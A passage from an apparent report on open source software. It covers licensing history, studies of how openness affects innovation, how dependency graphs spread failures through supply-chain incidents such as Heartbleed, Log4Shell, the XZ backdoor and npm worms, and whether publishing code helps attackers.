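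CERN soon stopped putting its web software in the public domain. According to Smith and Flückiger, the risk that somebody would make the code proprietary had become clearer by 1994, partly through the free software movement's warnings. On 15 November 1994, CERN announced that it would keep the copyright in new versions of its web server and license them to everyone for free. It said it wanted to make sure it got credit and to stop others from turning the software into a closed product. The licence achieved only the first aim, because it was permissive and required only an acknowledgement of CERN. Some years later CERN came to see this as a weakness, and it now mostly uses copyleft. By then it had long since stopped developing the web. In December 1994 its council approved a new particle accelerator under a tight budget, and other institutions took over the web work.

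### GCC and LLVM

Outsiders could get the software for both the web and Gopher, and the dispute was about the terms of use. The second comparison is between two compilers that were always free software, but whose developers had opposite views about letting outsiders use individual parts of the compiler.

A compiler translates source code into an executable. It usually has a front end, which reads a particular programming language, an optimiser, which makes the program faster, and a back end, which writes instructions for a particular kind of chip. If every front end works with every back end, supporting five languages on five chips takes five front ends and five back ends instead of 25 separate compilers. GCC, the GNU Project's compiler, already had these parts and supported several languages. But the parts were difficult to use outside GCC, and the project's leaders wanted to keep it that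 way.

In January 2000 somebody proposed turning GCC's back end into a library. *Re: Converting the gcc backend to a library?* (2000) rejected the proposal. The reply is generally attributed to Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project and wrote the first version of GCC. It explained that companies had written front ends for C++ and Objective-C, and would probably have kept them closed if they could. But a front end was only practical to use as part of GCC, whose copyleft licence required the whole to be free. If the back end were a separate library, a company could attach a closed front end to it, and the GNU Project would lose its leverage. The message described this policy as a firm conclusion after ten years of thought.

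The policy had succeeded in getting companies to release source code, but it later made some tools hard to build. An editor that renames a variable throughout a program, for example, needs the syntax tree, which is the compiler's internal map of how the program fits together. In *Re: clang vs free software* (2014), Stallman was answering a message about this problem. The argument against giving access to the whole tree was that it would make it easy to extend GCC with proprietary programs. The counterargument was that it would also have made it easy to add modern features to free editors such as Emacs. The fear of proprietary extensions also delayed plugins, which are add-ons that change how the compiler works. *GCC unplugged*, an article from the news site LWN, calls this fear the big stumbling block, though some developers also worried that a stable plugin interface would make GCC itself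 harder to change.

People close to GCC disagree about how deliberate all this was. Stallman said in 2015 that he had made GCC as modular as he knew how while finishing it as fast as he could. Metzger (2015), in *Re: Defending GCC considered futile*, accepted that about the early days but said that later attempts to make GCC's parts reusable had been discouraged. Joe Buck (2014), in a comment on *Stallman on GCC, LLVM, and copyleft*, complained that critics were out of date, since Stallman and the GCC developers had settled the legal objections to plugins in 2007. GCC has supported plugins since 2010, but by then programmers who wanted reusable compiler parts had an alternative.

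LLVM began in December 2000, less than a year after the refusal. Chris Lattner, who started it as a student, writes in *The Architecture of Open Source Applications (Volume 1)* that he designed it from the beginning as a set of reusable libraries with well-defined interfaces. He recalls that at the time it was very hard to reuse the parser from a compiler like GCC for anything else. LLVM also had a permissive licence.

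The two projects nearly merged. By 2005 Lattner was working at Apple, and his *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal* (Lattner, 2005) offered the GCC developers a version of GCC that used LLVM's optimiser and code generator. The connecting code was about 4,000 lines long, and anyone who didn't want LLVM could leave it switched off. This version mostly worked but was unfinished. For example, it could not yet produce the information programmers need for debugging, and it supported fewer chips than GCC. Lattner believed that LLVM's developers would sign their copyright over to the Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind GNU, if the GCC developers wanted to keep LLVM for the long term.

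Nothing came of the offer. Ten years later, in *Re: Contributing LLVM.org patches to gud.el*, Stallman (2015) wrote that he was stunned to learn of it and, with hindsight, wished they had accepted it. A year earlier, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *FSF's Richard Stallman Calls LLVM a 'Terrible Setback'* (2014), he had called LLVM "a terrible setback" because every contribution to it helped proprietary software as much as free software.

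Apple made Clang, LLVM's front end for C and related languages, the default in its developer tools in 2011 and dropped GCC two years later. The FreeBSD operating system made Clang its standard compiler on most machines in 2014, and Google moved Android and the Chrome browser to it. The designers of Rust, Swift and Julia, three languages that became popular in the 2010s, all used LLVM to generate machine code instead of writing that part themselves. As Stallman predicted, Nvidia and Intel both sell chips with closed compilers built on LLVM. GCC is still the usual compiler on Linux.

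The new languages are fairly good evidence that LLVM's modular design helped. A small team with an idea for a language could get fast programs on many chips without writing a back end. But the design may not explain all of this. GCC gained front ends too, for Ada, Fortran and Go among others, and LLVM differed from GCC in its licence as well as its architecture. In 2007 GCC moved to a newer version of the GNU licence, with stricter terms, and Apple never shipped a version released under it. Apple was also paying Lattner and other LLVM developers. A modular compiler with a copyleft licence and no rich sponsor might have done much worse, and we would know more about that if GCC had accepted Lattner's offer. The comparison doesn't give a rate of improvement either. Developers gained a second strong compiler, but nobody can say how good GCC would be today without it.

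### Granting access and giving up control

The difference between access and control is easier to measure in handheld computers. Boudreau's study, *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, followed 21 handheld systems from 1990 to 2004. Some owners made all the devices for their operating system themselves. Some licensed it to other hardware makers, as Palm did with Handspring and Sony. A few also gave up some control over the operating system itself, as Psion did in 1998 when it handed its system to a joint venture with several phone makers. Boudreau measured how quickly new devices appeared under each policy.

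Granting access to outside hardware makers sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times. The effect was largest at intermediate levels of licensing and smaller when systems were opened further. Giving up control as well added only about 20%. On Boudreau's most favourable estimate, a closed system that gets two new devices a year would get ten with intermediate licensing, and twelve if its owner also gave up control. This matches the prediction from the option theory that access should produce most of the effect.

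Crowding is one plausible reason why the most generous access did not produce the most devices. If thirty firms make nearly identical organisers, none of them can expect much profit from developing another. Boudreau's *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?* (2012) found something similar among software firms in the same industry. As more of them joined a handheld platform, the variety of programs grew, but on average the firms had less incentive to keep innovating because similar programs competed for the same customers.

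The data cover only 21 systems, and owners decided when to open them. Promising systems may attract licensees more easily, so some of the new devices may be due to a system's promise rather than to its being opened. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Counting devices also gives a new colour much the same weight as a new category of product. The fivefold figure is therefore best read as the upper end of the effect of access in one industry, which no longer exists in that form.

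PyTorch, Meta's open source AI toolkit, is a more recent test of giving up control. Outsiders had access from the start, but Meta controlled the project until September 2022, when it handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, with several of Meta's competitors on the board. The code and the licence didn't change, so the effect of the change in control is unusually easy to isolate. In *Igniting Innovation* (2024), Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that outside firms' participation in the project rose by about 25% after the move, while Meta's fell.

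Among the outside firms, the increase came from those that make complementary products, especially chip makers, and not from those that simply use PyTorch. This suggests that the risk of hold-up had been limiting outside firms. Chip makers have more to lose from hold-up because most of the work of adapting PyTorch to their hardware has no other use.

Whether PyTorch improved any faster is harder to tell. If, for illustration, outsiders made 20 of every 100 contributions before the move and Meta made 80, a 25% rise in outside contributions would add five, and a drop of just over 6% in Meta's would cancel it out. The handover's effect is also hard to separate from other events. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave chip makers a much stronger reason to work on AI software. That same November, Meta laid off 11,000 people, which might have reduced its contributions whoever controlled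 PyTorch. The contrast between chip makers and users suggests that a general AI boom isn't the full explanation, but the boom didn't affect all firms equally, so it could account for some of that contrast.

### Public APIs and the value of a firm

An API gives outsiders access to a technology without transferring any control over it. *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm* (2024), by Seth Benzell, Jonathan Hersh and Marshall Van Alstyne, estimates how offering one affects a firm by comparing publicly traded companies that opened APIs to outsiders with similar companies that didn't. One of its methods, synthetic control, builds a comparison for each adopter by blending several non-adopters whose market value had moved in the same way before the API opened. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards.

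Over 16 years, the firms with public APIs grew by 38.7% more than the comparison firms. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, which is still large for a big company. Firms that used APIs only internally showed no significant gain. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because a firm that builds internal APIs is probably also modern and well run. If good management explained the result, those firms should have gained too. Among the firms with public APIs, those that attracted more outside developers grew faster.

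Still, a company may open an API because its managers already see a chance to expand, and a comparison with other firms' past share prices can't fully account for that. The researchers also had funding from a company that sells API software and used data from such a company, which is a good reason to want a replication. Market value is also an odd measure of innovation, because it rises when a firm improves its products but also when it gets better at keeping customers from leaving.

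The same study also found that firms that opened APIs to outsiders became more likely to suffer a data breach. An API that lets an outside app fetch a customer's records can also expose those records to anyone who steals the app's credentials or finds a flaw in the API's checks. Providers can monitor and block users, but this evidently didn't cancel out the extra exposure. The growth estimate accounts for any damage that breaches did to the firms' own market value, but not for the harm to the people whose data leaked.

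### Cleaner tests from biology

In all these cases, the owner chose to open the technology, or at least chose when. Two biology studies come closer to an experiment, because the change in openness had little to do with how promising each mouse or gene was.

The first is about laboratory mice. Researchers use mice with engineered genes to study diseases such as cancer, and the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two important ways of making them. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made these mice much easier for academics to use. The agreements didn't cover other engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that built on the two groups. After the agreements, more new researchers began working with the mice that had become easier to use, and they took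 the work in more diverse directions, as the theory of cheap experiments predicts. Scientists also didn't create fewer new kinds of mice, as one might fear if openness took away the reward for making them. But most of these scientists were academics who cared about publications and grants, and a company that made its money by selling mice might have reacted differently.

The other study, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013), uses the race to sequence the human genome. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and sold access to its data under restrictive contracts. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, within about two years. The study compares these genes with those that were public from the start. Celera's genes led to 20–30% less subsequent research and product development,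 such as diagnostic tests, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

Williams measured what happened after genes were sequenced, so the estimate doesn't measure how much private money would have gone into sequencing if nobody could sell the results. The type of restriction matters too. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones and found that, on average, patents had no noticeable effect on later innovation. Patents make the information public, whereas Celera's customers had to sign a contract to see it. We therefore can't assume the 20–30% applies to every technology whose owner charges for it.

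### What it would cost to replace open source software

The most widely quoted number about open source software, $8.8 trillion, comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024). Because the software has no price, they estimated what it would cost to write. They identified widely used open source code from scans of companies' own software and from data on what public websites run. They then used a standard formula to convert the number of lines in each package into months of work, and programmers' wages to convert the months into money. Writing all of the code once would cost $4.15 billion, with estimates ranging from about $1.2 billion at Indian wages to $6.2 billion at American wages.

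Hoffmann and colleagues reached their $8.8 trillion estimate by supposing that open source software did not exist and every firm that uses a package had to write its own. That is about 2,100 times the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the code once, which means the same code would be written about 2,100 times on average. Under this assumption, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

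In reality, firms wouldn't each rewrite the software they use. Take a library that costs $50,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users. It is worth $50,000 by the first method and $100 million by the second. If the library vanished, some company would probably write a replacement and sell it for perhaps $500 a copy, or $1 million if every user bought one. Some users would instead share the cost of writing one, or decide they didn't need it. The $8.8 trillion is a fair estimate of what total duplication would cost, but it is too high as an estimate of what firms save compared with any likely alternative. It also leaves out products that exist only because the code was free, so the full value of open source software could be higher.

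Both figures value existing code at today's wages, so they don't measure the rate of innovation. The estimates would double if programmers' wages doubled, and they wouldn't fall if every open source developer stopped work tomorrow. A firm that doesn't have to write a web server can put its programmers on something new, but it can also pay the savings out to shareholders. To measure the effect on the speed of innovation, one would have to see what firms did with the savings.

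The study also found that about 5% of the developers created 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value, a result that has had less attention and may matter more. Openness lets anyone contribute, and having many people try things is important to the option theory, but a small group writes the code that everyone depends on. This is compatible with the theory if most of the experimenting happens in products built on the shared code. However, having more users won't necessarily make the shared code improve any faster.

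### Which kind of "faster"

| Evidence | What the numbers count | Closest meaning of "speed up" |
|---|---|---|
| Web and Gopher | Servers and traffic | Faster diffusion |
| GCC and LLVM | No consistent count; companies and languages that adopted LLVM | More products, faster diffusion |
| Boudreau, handhelds | New devices | More products |
| Benzell and colleagues, public APIs | The owner's market value | None directly |
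| Yue and Nagle, PyTorch | Firms' participation in the shared project | More work on the technology itself |
| Murray and colleagues, mice | Follow-on research and new researchers | More, and more varied, research |
| Williams, genome | Follow-on research and diagnostic tests | More research and more products |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The cost of replacing existing code | None; an estimate of savings |

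The largest effect in the table, Boudreau's fivefold acceleration, is for products that firms built on a platform they had permission to use. The PyTorch study covers work on the shared technology itself, where the gain from outsiders was much smaller and the original owner's effort declined. The biology studies come closest to measuring advances in knowledge, but a paper that uses an existing mouse in a new way is a different kind of progress from a better mouse. On the development of better mice, Murray and colleagues found only that openness did no harm.

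## How do failures spread when many systems share the same components?

Sharing components saves firms a lot of work, but it also means a single fault can reach thousands of them at once. How far a fault spreads depends on which programs rely on which others and how soon they adopt new versions.

### Counting what breaks

A dependency graph shows each piece of software as a point, with an arrow to every component it uses directly. If the raincoat program uses a chart library, and the chart library uses a package that formats numbers, that package is an indirect dependency of the raincoat program. Here is a small graph with five shared components and five programs.

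| Component or program | What it uses directly |
|---|---|
| Text padding | Nothing |
| Number formatter | Text padding |
| Date formatter | Text padding |
| Chart library | Number formatter |
| Table library | Number formatter, date formatter |
| Raincoat program | Chart library |
| Tide program | Chart library |
| Invoice program | Table library |
| Diary program | Date formatter |
| Card game | None of these |

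Suppose the text-padding package stops working. Both formatters need it, so they fail, and so does everything that needs a formatter. Four of the five programs break, all except the card game, even though none of the five lists the package as a dependency. If the chart library failed, only the raincoat and tide programs would break, although it is probably a far bigger piece of code.

Programs that use a shared component could keep working after a bad release if their developers had kept working copies of the old version, but often they haven't. Developers download components from a public registry with a tool called a package manager, and they commonly let it pick the newest compatible version. Repairs and bad releases therefore reach users equally quickly. A developer can lock each component to an exact version, but then repairs don't arrive until somebody updates the lock.

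### How dense the real graphs are

The JavaScript package registry, npm, is the most studied example. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. With indirect dependencies included, it relied on about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers (people who can publish new versions). Each of the five most relied-on packages had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on it, a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Code published from 20 maintainers' accounts could reach more than half of the registry.

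To see why indirect dependencies matter, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over each package in a given year, independently of the others. A program with three dependencies then has a 0.3% chance of including at least one bad package, while a program with 80 has a 7.7% chance. A bad npm package can also do a lot of harm because JavaScript gives each package the same powers as the whole program, so even a package that only pads text can read files and use the network.

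Zimmermann and colleagues also report that about 230 other packages rely on the average package. By their definitions, this should equal the average number of packages that a package relies on, which they put at 80, because both averages count the same pairs of packages. One of the two figures must therefore be wrong or cover a different set. The counts also give every package the same weight, however few people use it.

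Newer measurements show a similar structure. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, checked 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Just 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of the cases. The earlier study put the share of packages relying on vulnerable code at up to 40%, but its method was cruder, so the lower figure doesn't show that npm became safer. Not every affected package is open to attack, since a program may never use the faulty part of a library. In PyPI, the Python registry, *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies per package, though it counted repeated dependencies each time they appeared.

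### Left-pad and Heartbleed

Left-pad was an eleven-line package for padding text. In March 2016 its author, Azer Koçulu, lost a dispute with npm over the name of another of his packages, which the messaging company Kik wanted. He then withdrew all of his more than 250 packages from the registry. Developers around the world couldn't install or build their software, because Babel, a tool that many JavaScript projects use, relied on left-pad. Programs that were already running kept working.

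The error messages named the missing package, so nobody had to hunt for the cause. Another programmer published a replacement within about ten minutes, but Babel and others required the exact old version, so the failures continued until npm restored it about two and a half hours after the withdrawal. npm then stopped authors from removing a package on their own more than 24 hours after publishing it. The growth in npm dependencies also paused around 2016. Zimmermann and colleagues think left-pad may have put developers off adding dependencies, and they found the same pause when they excluded Koçulu's packages.

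Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, was much more dangerous. OpenSSL encrypts traffic between web servers and browsers. From March 2012 its releases did not check the length of one kind of message, so anyone on the internet could read scraps of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or the server's encryption keys. A Google researcher and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014. The web survey company Netcraft estimated that about 17% of secure web servers were exposed. About 900 people's social insurance numbers were stolen from Canada's tax agency. The total damage is unknown, because reading memory this way left no trace in ordinary logs.

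Two thirds of the web's servers may have used OpenSSL at the time, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from consulting. This is an almost pure case of the free-riding problem. Within weeks the Linux Foundation had set up a fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which large technology companies pledged several million dollars. Some of the money paid for two developers to work on OpenSSL full time.

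### Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record what they do. In versions released over several years, recording certain text could make the library fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker only had to get a program to record the right text, which might be as easy as typing it into a chat window. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, to the volunteers who maintained Log4j. It became public two weeks later.

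Google's analysts estimated that around 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main Java registry, relied on the vulnerable Log4j code. These made up about 4% of the registry, and most depended on the code only indirectly, often several levels down. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) counted 1.3 million components and 20.9 million links in the registry. Many commercial products also contained Log4j, and their owners had no easy way to find out. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined the episode, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer. The episode made inventories of software components a much higher priority for governments and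 large buyers.

Both of these cases involved an honest mistake, but XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, had a contributor who meant harm. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid and had told users he was struggling to keep up. From late 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. Collin gradually shared control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

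Two versions of XZ from February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held its secret key take over servers through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to them remotely. The attacker relied on an indirect dependency on XZ that OpenSSH's developers had never added. Several versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to work with another system component, which used XZ.

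Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because he was testing database software and noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should. He announced it on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. If Freund had not investigated the delay, the backdoor would probably have gone out with the next stable releases. The affected systems went back to older releases of XZ, and developers removed the route through which the backdoor had reached OpenSSH. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

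### Self-spreading attacks, 2025 and 2026

The XZ attack took more than two years. The recent attacks on registries are much quicker because they use worms, malware that spreads by copying itself automatically. When a developer installs an infected release, the worm steals the credentials on their machine, including any that allow publishing to the registry, and uses them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages.

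GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the first large npm worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained the malware.

In May 2026 a variant hit TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. They had exploited the project's automated release system to obtain its publishing permission, without stealing a maintainer's password.

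The TanStack attack also reached AI companies. The same campaign hit packages from Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes safety checks for AI applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack infected two employees' machines and that the attackers took some credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI reports finding no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. According to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), OpenAI had to replace the certificates that prove its apps are genuine, so Mac users had to update the apps. OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificates a month earlier, after its signing system downloaded a compromised copy of Axios, another popular npm package.

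The group behind the worm also published its source code that month. GitHub took the code down, but ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* (2026) notes that several copies probably survive. A strain known as ChainDrop followed in August, starting from one maintainer's account and compromising 1,381 versions of 444 packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. That figure counts normal downloads, and the number of infected machines must be far smaller.

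Attackers have also targeted AI tools directly. Three had bad releases in 2026: LiteLLM, which lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface; Tensorlake, which runs AI agents in isolated environments; and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

| Package | Month | How long the bad release was up | Downloads of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
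| Tensorlake | October | About 11 minutes until detection | About 13, at its usual rate |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | November | 31 minutes, then a second release for about 8 | Fewer than 200, at its usual rate |

The LiteLLM figures come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives the detection time and weekly downloads for Tensorlake, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for Microsoft's package. The bad releases were removed sooner in the later cases, but most of the difference in downloads is due to LiteLLM's popularity. At the rate people were downloading LiteLLM, they would still have downloaded about 30,000 copies in 39 minutes.

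Automatic updating also contributed in LiteLLM's case, as PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version each time. The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's case shows that a registry can remove a bad release without stopping the attacker. The second release went up after PyPI had quarantined the first, so whoever was responsible could still publish, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports.

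### Closed products fail too

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its closed-source Windows product, crashing about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. None of the open source failures above disrupted daily life as much in a single day. Closed software can also contain backdoors. In 2020 attackers hid one in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. It went unnoticed for about nine months, compared with five weeks for the XZ backdoor, but two cases are too few to establish whether backdoors are generally found sooner in open or closed software.

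A widespread failure requires a component that many systems share, that holds a powerful position within them, and whose updates arrive everywhere at once. The component doesn't have to be open, though openness does change some other aspects of how failures spread.

Open components tend to form deeper chains of dependencies than paid ones. If components had to be bought, left-pad wouldn't have been a separate package, because nobody would have negotiated a licence for its eleven lines of code. Each purchase also leaves an invoice, which serves as a crude inventory. CrowdStrike's customers knew they used its software, while firms with Log4j four levels down in a product they had bought had no such record. Open registries also let almost anyone publish. GitHub reports that more than 30,000 npm packages are published a day, and that hundreds of them contain malicious code.

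Responsibility also differs between companies and volunteer projects. CrowdStrike had staff, contracts and a list of customers, and Delta Air Lines could sue it. Open licences almost always disclaim liability, and the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no list of users to warn. Companies also interview and pay their employees, though they can still hire a spy. Lasse Collin handed control of XZ Utils to somebody he knew only through messages, at a time when no one else was offering to help.

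But open code is easier to repair. A stranger could replace left-pad within minutes, and Freund could trace a half-second delay to someone else's library, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to wait for CrowdStrike. Whether visible code is also easier to attack is a separate question. On balance, these failures spread as far as they did mostly because so many systems depended on the same components. Openness adds longer dependency chains and weaker responsibility for what is in them, partly offset by quicker repair.

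### Do the remedies work?

Paying maintainers is the obvious way to prevent flaws like Heartbleed. OpenSSL gained full-time developers and has had no flaw on the same scale since, but nobody knows how it would have done without them. Money might also have protected XZ, since a paid second maintainer would have given Jia Tan less opportunity. Paying maintainers does less against stolen credentials, but funding the registries helps. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open source security, pays for the two PyPI security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's maintainers to remove the bad releases and secure the project.

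Deciding whom to pay is difficult because the most popular package may not be the one whose neglect would do the most harm. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) argues that funders should look at a package's place in the whole network. But counting how many others rely on a package doesn't show what would change if its maintenance got better or worse. Text padding, for example, affects four of the five programs in the small graph above, but it may have nothing left to improve.

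Component inventories, often called software bills of materials, list everything inside a product. They would have saved much of the work of finding Log4j, and firms could have used them to check within minutes whether they had a bad version of XZ. But an inventory can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found. Robinson and colleagues found in their npm data that an average of 4 years and 11 months passed between the first vulnerable version of a package and a fix. Inventories also don't ensure that anyone acts on known flaws. Three years after Log4Shell, Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, even though safe versions were free and almost everybody in the industry had heard of the flaw.

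Signed releases help against an attacker who has only a stolen publishing key, but not against one who controls the project. Some registries support provenance, a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a release. When attackers compromised Axios in March 2026, the missing provenance was the telltale sign, according to StepSecurity (2026). ChainDrop's releases had valid provenance because the attackers had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account and put their code into the project itself, so the usual system built and signed it, as OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) records. Jia Tan was likewise entitled to sign XZ's releases.

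Vetting people has a similar weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 npm maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts. They assumed that attackers never get into a vetted account, but ChainDrop started in the account of an established maintainer.

Delaying updates may be the easiest remedy. If a package manager refuses any release less than three days old, most users never see a bad version that the registry removes within hours. Three days would have been far longer than needed to avoid the bad releases of LiteLLM, Tensorlake and Microsoft's package. Somebody still has to notice the problem during the wait, but security companies scan new releases, and three of them caught the Microsoft one. Urgent fixes need an exception, and a patient attacker can outlast the wait, as happened with XZ, where the malicious code went undetected for 34 days.

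By July 2026, according to GitHub (2026), its Dependabot tool delayed all updates except security fixes by three days by default. npm also let maintainers require a second approval before a release, and the coming version 12 of its package manager would run a package's installation scripts only if the user approved them. ChainDrop still spread to hundreds of packages the following month. The second approval was optional. Both ChainDrop and the Tensorlake malware ran during installation, which suggests that the attackers expected many developers to lack the new protection. It is too early to say how much these measures will achieve once most people have them.

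Locking and waiting both require numbered versions, which AI tools don't always have. Many AI agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for describing tools to a model. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the protocol's registry and found that it doesn't version tool definitions, which describe what a server offers to do. A server's operator can therefore change a tool after a developer has checked it, and the registry has no earlier definition for the developer to lock.

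## Does publishing code help attackers more than defenders?

Source code is as useful to someone who wants to exploit a flaw as to someone who wants to report it. People who favour publishing expect it to help defenders more than attackers. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote an influential account of how volunteers built Linux, summed this up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough readers, every fault will look obvious to somebody. Others trust secrecy, because an attacker who can't read the code has to look for flaws by trial and error.

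Cryptographers stopped relying on secret designs long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy knew how their cipher worked and to rely only on keeping the key secret. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole system takes years. The advice is less helpful for most other software, which contains an unknown number of mistakes and has no single key that, if kept secret, makes everything else safe to reveal.

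The "many eyes" argument also assumes that people read the code. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier repeats his 1999 warning that researchers are too busy to examine all published code. He cites GitHub research that found flaws went unnoticed for four years on average. The Heartbleed flaw lasted two years in one of the world's most widely used software libraries.

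### A model in which openness makes no difference

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued that under ideal conditions publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from a standard model of how software becomes more reliable with testing.

Suppose that testers find bugs at random and developers fix each one immediately. A bug that testers would run into r times an hour, on average, survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−rt), so it adds r·e^(−rt) to the program's expected failure rate. For any r, this is at most about 0.37/t, because testing has probably removed the easy bugs and the hard ones rarely turn up. Adding up all the bugs gives a failure rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing therefore roughly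 doubles the time an attacker needs to find a flaw.

Now suppose that every bug takes λ times as long to find without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate of λ between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table uses λ = 5, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Who can read the code | What the testing is worth | Time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
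| Neither testers nor attackers | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |

Hiding the code from everyone slows attackers down by a factor of five, but it also leaves them easier bugs to find, and the two effects cancel out.

A company that sells closed software seems to fit the last row, since its own staff can read the code, but Anderson answers that outsiders do most of the testing. Suppose 50 employees each spend 1,000 hours testing with the source code, and then 20,000 customers each spend 500 hours using a trial version without it. Even if λ is 100, the customers' 10 million hours are equivalent to 100,000 hours of testing with the code, twice what the employees did. The attacker's search then takes only 1.5 times as long as it would if everyone had the code. Anderson's answer fails if the company can search its own code on a much larger scale, which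 AI has now made possible.

### Who looks, who fixes and who updates

Anderson didn't think real software met these conditions. He meant the result to direct attention to the ways in which it doesn't.

One condition is that attackers and defenders search equally well. Volunteers mostly fix the faults that annoy them, while a hostile government can pay people to study one dull device driver for months. Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 0.1%. This problem affects open and closed software alike, but it seriously weakens the argument that code is secure if enough people can read it.

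Developers also don't fix every bug immediately. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame. Users can repair open code themselves, but nobody is obliged to do so.

Even a fix released promptly doesn't protect users who don't install it. It can leave them worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used flaws that already had patches. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if nobody else is likely to rediscover a flaw, publishing and fixing it may do more harm than good. Andy Ozment later found that different people did independently discover the same flaws in the operating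 system OpenBSD, which strengthens the case for fixing them.

### Comparing open and closed software

The best-known evidence that open code helps attackers comes from alerts on company networks. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Sam Ransbotham used two years of data from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious traffic. The 2010 version of the study covered 400 million alerts from 960 clients of one security firm, according to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*. Ransbotham matched the alerts to known flaws and classified each affected product as open or closed. Attacks on open source flaws began about three days sooner than attacks on closed source flaws, and their overall penetration among the firms was about 50% higher.

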